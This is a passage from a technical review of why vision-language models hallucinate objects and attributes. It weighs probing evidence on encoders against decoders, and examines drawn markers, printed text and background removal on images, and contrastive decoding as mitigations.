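The estimates may be too high, because VELens reads the image vectors after they have passed through layers of the decoder, and those layers may add associations. The vectors over a banana might rank "yellow" highly because the decoder links bananas with yellow, even if the encoder recorded nothing about the colour. Veikherman and colleagues found that detection fell to 10.4% under very heavy noise, which shows that the probe responds to the picture. But heavy noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so this test doesn't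 rule out that the decoder added "yellow" after recognising the banana.

Some of the errors may also come from the labels. To simplify the annotations, the researchers merged fine distinctions, so that "octagonal" counts as triangular and "off white" as grey. By these labels, a model that calls an octagonal sign "round" or "square" is wrong, but it had no access to the convention. The probe was trained on the same labels and could learn it. Any such error would then be counted as a case where the model had the visual evidence but didn't use it.

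The result also covers only the colour, material and shape of single objects. Veikherman and colleagues say that relations and counting would need a different kind of probe, because finding a cat and a dog separately doesn't establish which is on the left.

### Trying to use the evidence

If the evidence is present, directing the decoder to it should correct some answers. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by raising the attention from every word of the question to the image tokens inside the object's outline. The change multiplied those attention weights by about 7.4 before normalisation, at every layer. It corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. This difference supports the diagnosis that the evidence was present but unused. The 12% is unsurprising because the probe misses some evidence, and any method that changes wrong answers will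 sometimes produce a right one by chance.

Those two rates are not broken down by model. If they apply to LLaVA, the share of all its errors that the method corrects is

0.844 × 25.2% + 0.156 × 12% ≈ 23%.

The method also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. Without it, LLaVA gets about 39 of 100 questions wrong. The method would fix nine of those errors and introduce three, leaving about 33. A stronger adjustment would correct more errors, but at the next strength tested, which multiplied the attention by about 20, the share of correct answers made wrong doubled to 10%.

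This gain is real but modest, and it depends on the dataset's annotations to show the model where the object is. A user asking about a traffic light wouldn't supply such annotations, so Veikherman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. Even with the location given, three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so the 84.4% is far higher than the share of errors that a known inference-time fix can remove.

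The model may be able to locate the relevant evidence itself. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that the deeper layers of several VLMs often attend to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. It reports that using this attention to choose which regions to highlight, and masking other parts, consistently improved accuracy without any training for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. However, attention to the right region is weaker evidence than a positive probe that the model failed to use information it had, because a decoder can attend to a traffic light whose colour the encoder failed to record.

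### Encoders that do better than the models built on them

Another way to look for unused evidence is to skip the decoder and answer the question directly from the encoder's vectors. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) did this for six visual tasks that require no outside knowledge. In one, the model has to pick which of two objects marked with boxes is closer to the camera. In the matching tasks, it has to pick which of four labelled points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another.

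For most tasks the direct readout needed no training. To match points, the researchers compared the encoder's vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four candidates and took the most similar one. Only the depth task needed a trained component, which predicted distance from the vectors. They then gave the same tasks to a VLM with the same encoder, once with the picture and once with a blank image. These are the accuracies for CLIP, the type of encoder that LLaVA uses:

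| Task | Direct readout | VLM | VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Which picture has the same art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Same point under new light or viewpoint | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Which picture shows a different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |
| Same body part or object part | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Part with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |

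On most of these tasks, the VLM did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. The needed information still reached the decoder. When Fu and colleagues applied their readout to the vectors after the projector and inside the decoder's layers, it still worked, apart from some sharp drops at the last layer.

The comparison somewhat favors the readout, which receives the coordinates of the points, while the VLM has to find small dots in the picture, read their labels and connect them to the letters in the question. The study's main models were also unusual because training had updated only the projector and left the decoder unchanged. But Fu and colleagues also found drops in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the vision encoder along with the rest of the model, so the effect isn't confined to models with projector-only training. All of these models are now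 old, and the tasks don't measure hallucination directly.

Fu and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. They first kept the model's weights fixed and learned up to ten extra vectors to put before the question, using 1,000 examples of each task. These vectors are roughly the best prompt an optimiser can find, but they helped only a little. The researchers then trained one part of the model at a time on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable parameters in each case. Training the decoder helped more than training the encoder or the projector on most tasks. Afterwards, the decoder attended more to the marked points and largely stopped favouring certain answer letters.

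So an inference-time fix may not work even when the model has the visual evidence and fails to use it. The evidence was in the vectors, but better prompts failed to bring it out, while training the decoder succeeded. This gives some support to the argument that the cause lies in training, although it points to the decoder's training rather than the encoder.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained probes on the output of the encoder and of the projector, and compared them with the answers the model gave in words. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B differ sharply by task:

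| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on projector | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds, the projector preserves almost all the visual evidence, yet the model still answers wrongly four times out of five. To check that the probes weren't just memorising, Chandhok and colleagues also trained them on randomly shuffled labels, which a trustworthy probe should predict poorly.

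A good probe score still doesn't show that the decoder could have given the answer. The probe learned from labelled photographs which vectors go with "basset" and which with "bloodhound", but the decoder may never have learned that connection. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. If the decoder can't link the vectors to the names, changing the rule for choosing among its words won't supply the link. The pirate's eagle may be a similar case, since it also depends on telling apart two members of a broad category. VELens instead reads the vectors with the decoder's own word matrix, so a positive result means that the connection to the word exists somewhere in the model.

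*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) uses probes to distinguish errors caused by a failure of visual evidence from errors that occur because the model lacks knowledge of what is pictured. Probes on the image tokens of a single layer separated the two well, with average scores of 93.5 to 95.9 out of 100 across four model families. Probes on the vector at the end of the prompt scored only 57.5 to 60.5, so the findings can depend on where the probe is applied.

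The spatial task shows that a probe can also miss information the encoder has captured. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63% of those questions correctly, although the probe on its encoder reached only 50%. The larger 13-billion-parameter version answered 74% correctly with almost the same probe score. Chance was 25%, and the decoder scored 25.6% without any image, so the model wasn't relying on text. By the data processing inequality, the information must have been in the encoder's vectors. The probe probably missed it because Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of all patches before training the probe, which discards most of the information about which patch was where. The decoder receives each patch's vector separately. They conclude that encoders are weak at representing spatial arrangement, but their own figures show that this encoder captured more of it than the probe detected.

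### Does the encoder detect what the model gets wrong?

The studies discussed so far concern attributes, matching and recognition. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied object hallucination itself in *NoLan*. They collected the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly on the random version of POPE. For each one, they compared CLIP's vector for the image with its vector for the text "A photo of a [object]", and treated a high similarity as a "yes". This check answered 83.0% of these questions correctly. They concluded that hallucinations come mainly from the decoder's language prior, and based a decoding method on that conclusion.

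The other reported figures undermine this reading. The check had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 98.3%, which, together with its accuracy, imply that the object was present in about 82% of the cases. Most of the errors were therefore objects LLaVA had missed, and a check that always answered "yes" would also have scored about 82%. In the remaining cases, LLaVA had claimed to see an absent object, and the encoder check was right in only about 15% of those. A stricter similarity threshold might have done better, but this experiment does not support the claim that the encoder correctly rejects the objects the model hallucinates.

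As a second piece of evidence, Ren and colleagues compared the model's word probabilities with and without the image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so the image changed the probabilities less when the model was wrong. This would happen if a strong prior overrode good evidence or if the encoder supplied little evidence, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of failure occurred.

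### Evidence that the encoder matters

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, argue that researchers have blamed the decoder too readily. When the answer is a single "yes" or "no", there is little earlier text to mislead the model, and they think that faulty visual features then play a larger part. They changed the visual input of LLaVA-1.5-7B in four ways and measured its average accuracy on POPE:

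| Change | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Noise added to the image | 73.9% |
| Image shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% |

The first two changes show only that destroying visual evidence causes errors, which nobody disputes. They don't explain why the model fails on clear pictures. The change to a stronger encoder is much better evidence, because it removed errors the original model made on undamaged images.

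Some of the gain could come from changes to the projector or decoder, however. These encoders produce vectors of different lengths, so the projector must have changed along with the encoder, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how they trained the new projector or whether they adjusted the decoder.

They also report two correlations. For 500 images on which the model answered every question correctly, the average similarity between the model's image vector and the vector of a true caption was 0.158. For 500 images with at least one error, it was −0.122. This difference is consistent with a representation failure, but crowded or unusual pictures could both match their captions less well and cause more errors. The second correlation comes from heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answer. Compared with correct cases, the heat map was more spread out when the model missed an object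 that was present and more concentrated when it reported an object that was absent. These maps depend on every step from the pixels to the answer, so a decoder that uses the wrong region could produce the same pattern.

Finally, Xu and colleagues found that they could flip the model's answers with small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. These changes altered the projected image vectors by 5.7% on average and the decoder's text vectors by 2.6%. The flips show that many answers are close to the boundary between "yes" and "no", but not which part of the model is responsible. Ordinary photographs also don't contain noise optimised to cause errors.

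### How both findings can hold

A large majority of the errors could still be utilization failures, even though changing the encoder helped. The stronger encoder lowered LLaVA's error rate on POPE from 15.8% to 13.6%, removing about one error in seven. Even if all of those were representation failures, the other six sevenths would still need an explanation.

Visual evidence comes in degrees, so a single error can involve both missing and unused evidence. Suppose the language prior favours "parrot" over "eagle" by two points on the logit scale, and the image adds 1.5 points to "eagle". The model writes "parrot". A probe would find the evidence for the eagle, so this counts as a utilization failure. But either a sharper encoder signal, worth 2.5 points, or a decoding method that halved the prior's influence would correct the answer. The share of errors that a better encoder can fix and the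 share that better decoding can fix may therefore add up to more than 100%.

A better encoder doesn't guarantee a better model. In the study by Fu and colleagues, DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions, scored 53.6% at matching parts of objects when they read the vectors directly, compared with 38.4% for CLIP. But the VLM built on DINOv2 scored only 22.5%, compared with 29.7% for the one built on CLIP. SigLIP, which improved LLaVA's results on POPE, learned from images paired with text, as CLIP did. The POPE result doesn't show whether SigLIP's vectors contain more detail or are just easier for a decoder to read.

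The balance probably varies with the question as well. Veikherman and colleagues asked about objects that were in the picture, and a model can often read the colour of a large object from a few patches. POPE also asks about absent objects. To answer correctly that there is no dog, the model has to find nothing resembling one in any patch, and a vague or misleading vector for a single patch can be enough to cause a false "yes". A high rate of unused evidence about colours therefore may not hold for questions about absent objects.

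### Testing models whose internals are closed

Researchers outside the companies that build the strongest commercial models can't probe the models' internals, so they must infer the cause of an error from behaviour. *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test built for this purpose from 124 scenes, most of them computer-generated. Each scene contains an unusual object that is easy to overlook. A second version of the scene lacks an object that one would expect there.

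The test changes one thing at a time. To strengthen the visual evidence, it crops the picture, first to the unusual object and its neighbours and then to the object alone. To strengthen misleading text, it keeps the whole picture and puts a false statement before the question. The statement ranges from "I suspect there is no" to "I am certain there is no" such object. A matching set of prompts tests for false claims about the missing object. Wang and colleagues compute two scores. The first is the share of present objects that the model recognises in the crops. The second starts at 100 and falls as the model makes more errors across the levels of misleading text.

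| Model | Recognition in crops | Resistance to misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The commercial models, which newer versions have since replaced, scored higher on both recognition and resistance to misleading text, but the gap was far larger for resistance. GPT-5.2 beat LLaVA-1.5 by about 20 points on recognition and by 63 on resistance. The larger Qwen model was no better than the smaller one at recognising objects in the crops and only slightly better at resisting the text. Much of the commercial models' advantage over the older open models therefore seems to come from how they weigh the image against the text. However, a user's false statement isn't quite the same as a language prior, because a model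 may agree with a confident user even if it would have predicted something else from text alone.

Wang and colleagues also combined the two changes in four InternVL2.5 models. Cropping reduced the number of missed objects at every level of misleading text, and stronger misleading text increased it in every crop. For most of the models, the two effects were roughly additive. A small check with 50 real photographs showed the same trends.

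The crops don't show whether the original evidence was missing or unused. A crop enlarges the object, so the encoder may record details it had lost before. But a crop also removes competing objects, which may make it easier for the decoder to use evidence that was already there. In both cases, the model recognises an object it had denied, without any change to its weights.

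## Drawing markers on the image

A marker points to an object and leaves most of its surroundings visible, whereas a crop removes everything around it. People often mark photographs this way, for example by circling a face, and models have learned from many such pictures.

### From red circles to numbered regions

Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, found that CLIP responds to a plain red circle drawn on an image. To match the names of a bird's body parts to points in a photograph, they circled each point in red on a separate copy and had CLIP score every copy against every name. This matched 58.2% of the names to the right points, compared with 25.5% for cropping around each point and 8.2% for random matching. They suggest the circle did better because it keeps the context that a crop removes.

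CLIP probably learned this from the web. Shtedritski and colleagues found red circles in a public collection of photographs, but the circles were rare, and only the larger versions of CLIP responded to them reliably. News outlets often circle criminals and missing people, and a circle around a person made CLIP more likely to match that person with a description of a criminal or a missing person. So a marker can add a false description as well as remove one.

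*Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to whole scenes. A segmentation program divides the picture into regions, and software writes a number on each. A user can then ask what is in region 3, and the model can refer to regions by number in its answers. If a number overlaps two objects, the model may link it to the wrong one. The software therefore numbers small regions first, excludes them when placing numbers on larger ones, and puts each number as far as possible from its region's edges.

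Yang and colleagues wanted GPT-4V to connect words with places in an image, and they did not measure hallucination. They found that some models could not refer to the marks and that only GPT-4V clearly benefited from them.

### What a marker changes inside the model

Suppose the pirate's eagle fills a square 98 pixels wide after LLaVA-1.5's software resizes the picture. The eagle covers 49 of the 576 patches, and a thin box drawn around it runs through the 24 patches at the square's edge. The encoder mixes information between patches at every layer, so the box can also change the vectors of patches it doesn't touch. The decoder may then attend to the image differently.

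Drawing a marker on the image could help when the model has the visual evidence but doesn't use it. Veikherman and colleagues corrected about a quarter of such errors by raising the decoder's attention to the right region. A marker is meant to have the same effect by changing only the image, so it can also be used on commercial models whose internals are closed.

If resizing has blurred a detail such as the eagle's hooked beak, a box won't restore it, and on a very small object the line may cover some of the remaining pixels. But the program that places the box can work on the full-size picture with its own encoder, so the box's position can add new information by showing that something is there.

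### Choosing a marker for each picture

The main attempt to use markers against hallucination comes from Woo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination*. Their method, BBVPE, works as follows:

1. SAM 2, a segmentation model, finds the objects in the picture and returns their coordinates. It does not name them.
2. A second network, the router, looks at the picture and scores each option in a fixed pool. The options include a box, a circle, an arrow, a point at the object's centre, a crop, a "reverse blur" that blurs everything except the objects, and no marker at all.
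3. Software applies the option with the highest score to the objects that SAM 2 found.
4. The VLM receives the changed picture and the user's question.

The router is a small trainable network on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. To train it, Woo and colleagues took images from COCO's training set and asked the VLM six questions about each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. They repeated the questions with every marker and labelled each image with the marker that produced the most correct answers, discarding ties. Each VLM needs its own router, because the markers that worked best for one did not carry over to another.

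Six questions allow only seven scores, so one borderline answer can decide which marker counts as best. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that the training signal is subtle, and they report unstable training and some overfitting. The router also doesn't receive the user's question, so it picks the same marker whether the user asks about a dog or a lamp.

These are their results on CHAIR-S, the percentage of captions that name at least one absent object:

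| Model | No marker | Random marker | Best fixed marker | Router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 56.3 | 46.3 | 27.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 53.6 | 53.7 | 48.5 | 41.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.9 | 45.2 | 36.5 | 32.0 | 8.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.5 | 39.0 | 33.9 | 31.7 | 7.4 |

The "best fixed marker" is the one that works best overall for that model. The "oracle" picks the best marker for each picture after checking the results against the true annotations.

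A random marker did about as well as no marker, so pointing out the objects does not help in general. Any benefit depends on matching the marker to the model and the picture. Woo and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so the gains cannot come from narrower sampling, the problem Bendre and colleagues found with contrastive decoding.

The gains on POPE were much smaller. Across the four models and the three versions of the test, the router raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points over no marker, where half a point is 15 answers. The best fixed marker changed accuracy by −0.5 to +0.8 points.

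Some of this gain came from recognizing more of the objects that were present, rather than from hallucinating less. On the adversarial version, the router raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.5% to 86.0%. The precision and recall figures imply that it found about 33 more real objects, but that its false "yes" answers also rose, from about 82 to about 100. For Claude 3 Sonnet on the same version, the reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of 76.9%, slightly below the result without markers, although the paper gives 78.0%. On the other two versions, GPT-4o's precision and recall both improved.

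There is some evidence that what the router learned applies beyond its training data. A router that Woo and colleagues trained on COCO also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.5 points on POPE questions about pictures from GQA, a different dataset. The method is also fairly fast, taking 66 milliseconds per token, compared with 44 without it and 111 for a well-known form of contrastive decoding.

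### Why the oracle does so well

Woo and colleagues treat the oracle figures, the most striking in the paper, as an upper bound for a perfect router and as evidence that the right marker can greatly reduce hallucination. The bound is correct but not very informative, because choosing an option after seeing the true answers will produce a good score even if every option is equally useless.

In a made-up example, a model answers 100 yes/no questions. It is firmly right on 75 and firmly wrong on five. On the other 20, it is so close to undecided that any small change to the pixels leaves it with a 50% chance of being right. It averages 85% with or without a marker, whichever marker is used, so no marker helps.

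Now make eight versions of each picture. (Eight is the number of descriptions per picture in the rating prompt that Woo and colleagues printed.) If the oracle may choose the best version for each question, it fails on an undecided question only when all eight tosses come out wrong, which happens once in 256 times. Its accuracy is

75% + 20% × (1 − 1/256) ≈ 95%.

The paper's oracle has a harder task because it must choose one version per picture. With six questions per picture and the same assumptions, it would still score about 94%. On POPE, GPT-4o's oracle actually scored between 91.9% and 93.5%, compared with 85.5% to 87.3% for the model without markers.

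Captions behave the same way. Suppose that a share p of captions contain an absent object, and that several captions of one picture go wrong independently. The chance that all k of them contain an absent object is pᵏ. For GPT-4o, p is 0.449, and three captions give

0.449³ ≈ 9.1%,

which is close to the oracle's 8.4%. The same calculation gives 24.8% for LLaVA-1.5, 15.4% for InstructBLIP and 5.7% for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the oracle scored 27.7%, 18.5% and 7.4%. Real captions of the same picture are not independent, because a difficult picture causes errors repeatedly, so matching the oracle would take more than three. But the oracle apparently had about eight to choose from.

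So the oracle results are roughly what we'd expect from picking the best of several equally good captions. They don't show that a well-chosen marker would remove four fifths of GPT-4o's faulty captions. A fair comparison would also give the oracle eight versions of each picture with meaningless changes, such as a dot in a random corner, and count only the difference between the two results as an effect of the markers.

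The router's results are much better evidence, because the router doesn't use the test answers. It did better than a randomly chosen marker, so some of the differences between markers can be predicted from the picture.

### Caption length and the choice of the best marker

The router's gain on CHAIR could still come partly from shorter captions. Woo and colleagues don't report caption length or how many real objects the captions covered.

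Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, show how large this effect can be. They ran an unchanged LLaVA-1.5 on the same 400 images and varied only the maximum caption length:

| Average length | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| 84.2 words | 51.3% | 17.9% |
| 60.8 words | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 49.5 words | 28.0% | 10.7% |

Shortening captions from 84 to 61 words lowered CHAIR-S by 14.8 points and CHAIR-I by 4.1. For the same model, Woo and colleagues' router lowered CHAIR-S by 16.5 points and CHAIR-I by 3.2. Shorter captions could therefore produce a similar improvement without any marker. Some markers might themselves shorten captions, since a crop or a blurred background leaves less to describe.

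The published figures allow a crude check of whether the captions named fewer objects. If each named object is false with probability q, independently of the others, then a caption that names n objects contains at least one false object with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. We can solve for n by using CHAIR-I as q and CHAIR-S as the probability for the whole caption. For LLaVA-1.5, n falls from 5.0 without a marker to 3.9 with the router, so the captions probably named fewer objects. For GPT-4o, n rises from 7.1 to 7.7. The independence assumption is not quite right, because false objects cluster in certain captions, and the true counts may be quite different. But the formula gives a lower n for the shorter captions in Sandhu and colleagues' data. Shorter captions therefore seem to explain part of the gain for LLaVA-1.5 and less, or none, of the gain for GPT-4o.

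Woo and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate LLaVA-1.5's descriptions on five criteria, including accuracy, detail and the absence of invented content. The router raised the total from 35.2 to 36.4 out of 50 and improved the ratings for both detail and comprehensiveness, which counts against the idea that it merely shortened the captions. The best fixed marker, a point at the centre of each object, lowered the total to 33.0 and the rating for avoiding invented content from 7.5 to 6.9, even though it had improved the CHAIR score. Either the marker made the descriptions worse in ways that CHAIR does not measure, or GPT-4o's ratings are unreliable. Either way, the CHAIR gain from a fixed marker looks less impressive.

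The best fixed marker varied by model and benchmark. For GPT-4o, it was a crop on POPE and the reverse blur on CHAIR. For LLaVA-1.5, it was the reverse blur on POPE and the centre point on CHAIR. Woo and colleagues seem to have chosen each marker on the benchmark where they then reported its score, and they don't describe using separate images to choose it. This would tend to inflate the reported scores, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average.

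How much this matters depends on the number of captions, which the paper doesn't give. With 500 captions, a common number for this test, a rate of 44.9% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If seven markers all had no effect and their scores varied independently, the best would look about three points better than it was. GPT-4o's gain was 8.4 points, so selection could explain some of it but probably not all. On POPE, where the best fixed marker raised the score by less than a point, selection could explain the whole gain.

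### Small changes of style

A fixed marker is useful only if its effect is stable. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B. The models had to identify which of two marked points was closer to the camera, or which marked point in a second picture corresponded to a marked point in the first. The pictures and questions stayed the same across 16 marker styles, which differed in colour, shape, size and label position.

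Accuracy changed by up to 21%, and no style was best or worst for every model. On the depth task, the size of the marker and the position of its label usually mattered more than the marker's colour or shape. Still, changing the default red marker to blue moved Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead of Llama 4 Scout.

Feng and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit this to make a model look better without improving it. On a small set of depth questions, square markers lowered InternVL3-8B's score from 76.5% to 63.5% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 77.7% to 84.7%. With larger label text instead, InternVL3-8B came out slightly ahead of Gemini. To prevent such manipulation, Feng and colleagues recommend averaging results over several styles and releasing clean images with the coordinates of the marks, so that others can redraw them.

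Even changes in JPEG compression that people can hardly see changed the ranking on the small depth test. This supports the assumption behind the coin-toss illustration, that many answers are close enough to the boundary for almost any pixel change to flip them. But some of the variation is systematic. When Feng and colleagues compared styles on the same resampled questions, every model had at least one style that differed reliably from the default.

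These tasks don't measure hallucination, and their questions include the markers. A model that can't find point B has to guess, but a question about a dog makes sense without a marker, so the effects on hallucination could be smaller. Still, the finding that the best marker style varies between models agrees with Woo and colleagues' results, and it means a user can't assume a marker will keep working after a model update.

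### Writing on the image

Text on the image can have much larger effects. Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, added a white strip below each picture and printed the question there, like a subtitle. The strip took up about 5% of the picture's height. In the main condition the model received only the picture, with no separate text question. They tested three models on 1,000 questions from the adversarial version of POPE:

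| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and text question | 80.2% | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| Same, with a blank strip | 80.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |
| Question in both picture and text | 83.0% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Question in the picture, plus a text instruction to answer it | 82.1% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Question only in the picture | 84.3% | – | – |

The last row is empty for the two older models because they described the picture instead of answering the printed question. When told to answer it, they said "yes" 99% of the time. The blank strip made almost no difference, so the printed text was the cause, not the changed layout.

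Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to the CLIP encoders. In 35 test pictures, attention in CLIP's last layer was far higher on the patches with text than on the others. The training data for Qwen's encoder included documents and pictures containing text, and the printed question changed the encoder's vectors very little. The same strip of text helped one model and caused the collapse in two others, apparently because their encoders had different training data.

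As Qwen's accuracy improved, its share of "yes" answers rose from 32% to 38%. If half of the 1,000 questions had the answer "yes", these figures imply that Qwen missed about 50 fewer objects, while its false "yes" answers rose from about 9 to about 18. So on POPE the method helped the model find objects but did not reduce object hallucination. Wang and colleagues do report fewer false objects in captions. With the instruction printed in the picture, CHAIR-S fell from 32.3% to 24.7% and CHAIR-I from 8.8% to 6.7%. They show one example in which the new caption is longer and more accurate, but give no average length. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some noise to all these figures.

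Text on the image can also be false. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (October 2026), Mohammad and Younis pasted the name of an absent object onto photographs and asked open models whether the object was there. As a control, they pasted the name of an object that was present. The difference in errors measures how much a model relies on the word. This measure predicted well which models would say "yes" to absent objects when real photographs contained misleading handwritten stickers. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.76 over 30 models and 0.93 over nine that they had set aside for testing.

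In a related test, they pasted sentences that denied a visible object. The models these sentences misled still had an average confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on clean pictures, so a user couldn't rely on low confidence to reveal the mistake. This makes object names risky markers. If a detector mistakes a cat for a dog and software writes "dog" beside it, a model that relies heavily on text in the image may repeat the error. A plain box in the same place would leave the model to identify the animal itself.

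### Removing the background

Some markers highlight part of an image by hiding or fading the rest. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced an automatic version, in which a model produces a heat map of the regions relevant to the question and software darkens the others.

Tomita, Hayashi and Kaneko (2025), in *The Role of Background Information in Reducing Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with POPE-style questions about 3,860 COCO photographs. With a heat map from CLIP, accuracy barely changed, from 86.2% to 86.5%. When they limited the darkening so that every region kept at least half its strength, accuracy rose to 88.6%. Most of this gain came from finding objects that were present, which the model did 92.4% of the time, up from 89.2%. False "yes" answers about absent objects fell only from 16.7% to 15.3%.

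They then tried a perfect marker, using COCO's own outlines to hide everything except the object in the question. LLaVA-1.5 recognised only 71.8% of the objects, compared with 89.2% in the normal pictures. Keeping the background at a tenth of its strength raised this to 86.7%, and keeping it at half strength restored it completely. Recognition fell most for small objects. A small grey shape is easier to recognise as a computer mouse when there is a keyboard beside it.

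Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found the opposite. They tested counting and identification on popular subjects, where what a model has memorised can lead it to a wrong answer. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, nearly doubling it.

The two findings are compatible, because a background can suggest either the right answer or the wrong one. A keyboard makes a real mouse easier to recognise, but it also makes a model more likely to report a mouse on a desk that has none. Tomita and colleagues could use outlines only for objects that were present, so their test with the hidden background measured only the harm of hiding it. Hiding the background might well help with the absent objects in POPE's adversarial version, but someone using the method has to decide whether to hide it before knowing if the object is there.

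### Wrong boxes and absent objects

Suppose a user asks whether a picture contains a dog, and software draws a box around any dog before the VLM receives the picture. The software first needs a detector that can determine whether there is one. If the detector finds nothing, the software draws nothing, and the VLM receives the same picture that led it to report a dog. The missing box would be informative only if the VLM also had the information that a detector had checked for dogs, which the pixels don't contain.

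A reliable detector would make the marker unnecessary for this question, because the software could use the detector's answer directly or pass it to the VLM as text. An unreliable detector will sometimes mark a cat as a dog, which may make the VLM more likely to say "yes". A marker can improve on the detector only if the VLM accepts the correct boxes and rejects the wrong ones, which requires it to recognise dogs fairly well already.

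BBVPE avoids this circularity because SAM 2 marks objects without naming them or referring to the question. The markers therefore don't indicate whether any of the objects is a dog, but they can still help a model correct a misidentification. In Woo and colleagues' opening example, a model mistakes a zebra for a horse, and only some of the markers correct the error.

Markers could help more with questions about attributes and relations. A detector can find the pirate's bird without recording whether its wings are open, and a box around the bird could then help the VLM answer that. Attribute and relation errors are more common than false objects, but Woo and colleagues left them for future work.

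The position of the marker also matters. In preliminary tests, Woo and colleagues got better results with COCO's true object coordinates than with those from SAM 2. Tomita and colleagues compared CLIP's heat maps with the true outlines of the objects. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 11.7% when LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly and 4.8% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that more accurate placement improves answers, since large objects are easier both to locate and to recognise. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a more direct test on a model trained to draw its own marks. Moving the marks to their mirror positions lowered results on several tasks to about the level without marks, which suggests that the misplaced marks neither helped nor harmed the model on those tasks.

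### Newer models

The strongest models Woo and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and the evidence on newer models is indirect. Mohammad and Younis included Qwen3-VL among their open models, but they studied misleading text, not markers meant to help. Feng and colleagues tested models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on depth and matching tasks.

The clearest positive result from 2026 is for a different task, grading work from images. *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (2026) tested eight models, and each was most accurate in a setting that used bounding boxes, although results varied widely between models. The boxes also used far fewer tokens than the full image, so the models probably received the boxed regions as crops. If so, the gain may come from larger, clearer text and from leaving out irrelevant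 material, and drawing a box around the same region of the full image might not produce it.

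## Changing how the next word is chosen

Decoding methods change the scores the software uses to pick each word. Unlike a marker, they don't change the picture or the question the model receives. In the pirate example, the goal would be to lower the score of "parrot" relative to "eagle".

### Subtracting a degraded run

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for each token, once on the real input and once on a degraded version of it. The degraded run is meant to show what the model would write from its language prior when the visual evidence is poor. If a token has the logit z in the normal run and z* in the degraded run, its new score is

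z_cd = (1 + α)z − αz* = z + α(z − z*)

where α sets the strength and is usually 1. Only differences between tokens matter, because softmax ignores any amount added to every logit. A token therefore gains if the good input raises its score more than it raises its rivals' scores.

Three widely used versions differ in how they degrade the second run:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds random noise to the image.
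- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction, for example that the model is a confused object detector.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) changes neither. After the decoder's early layers, it keeps only the image tokens that received the least attention and runs the remaining layers on those.

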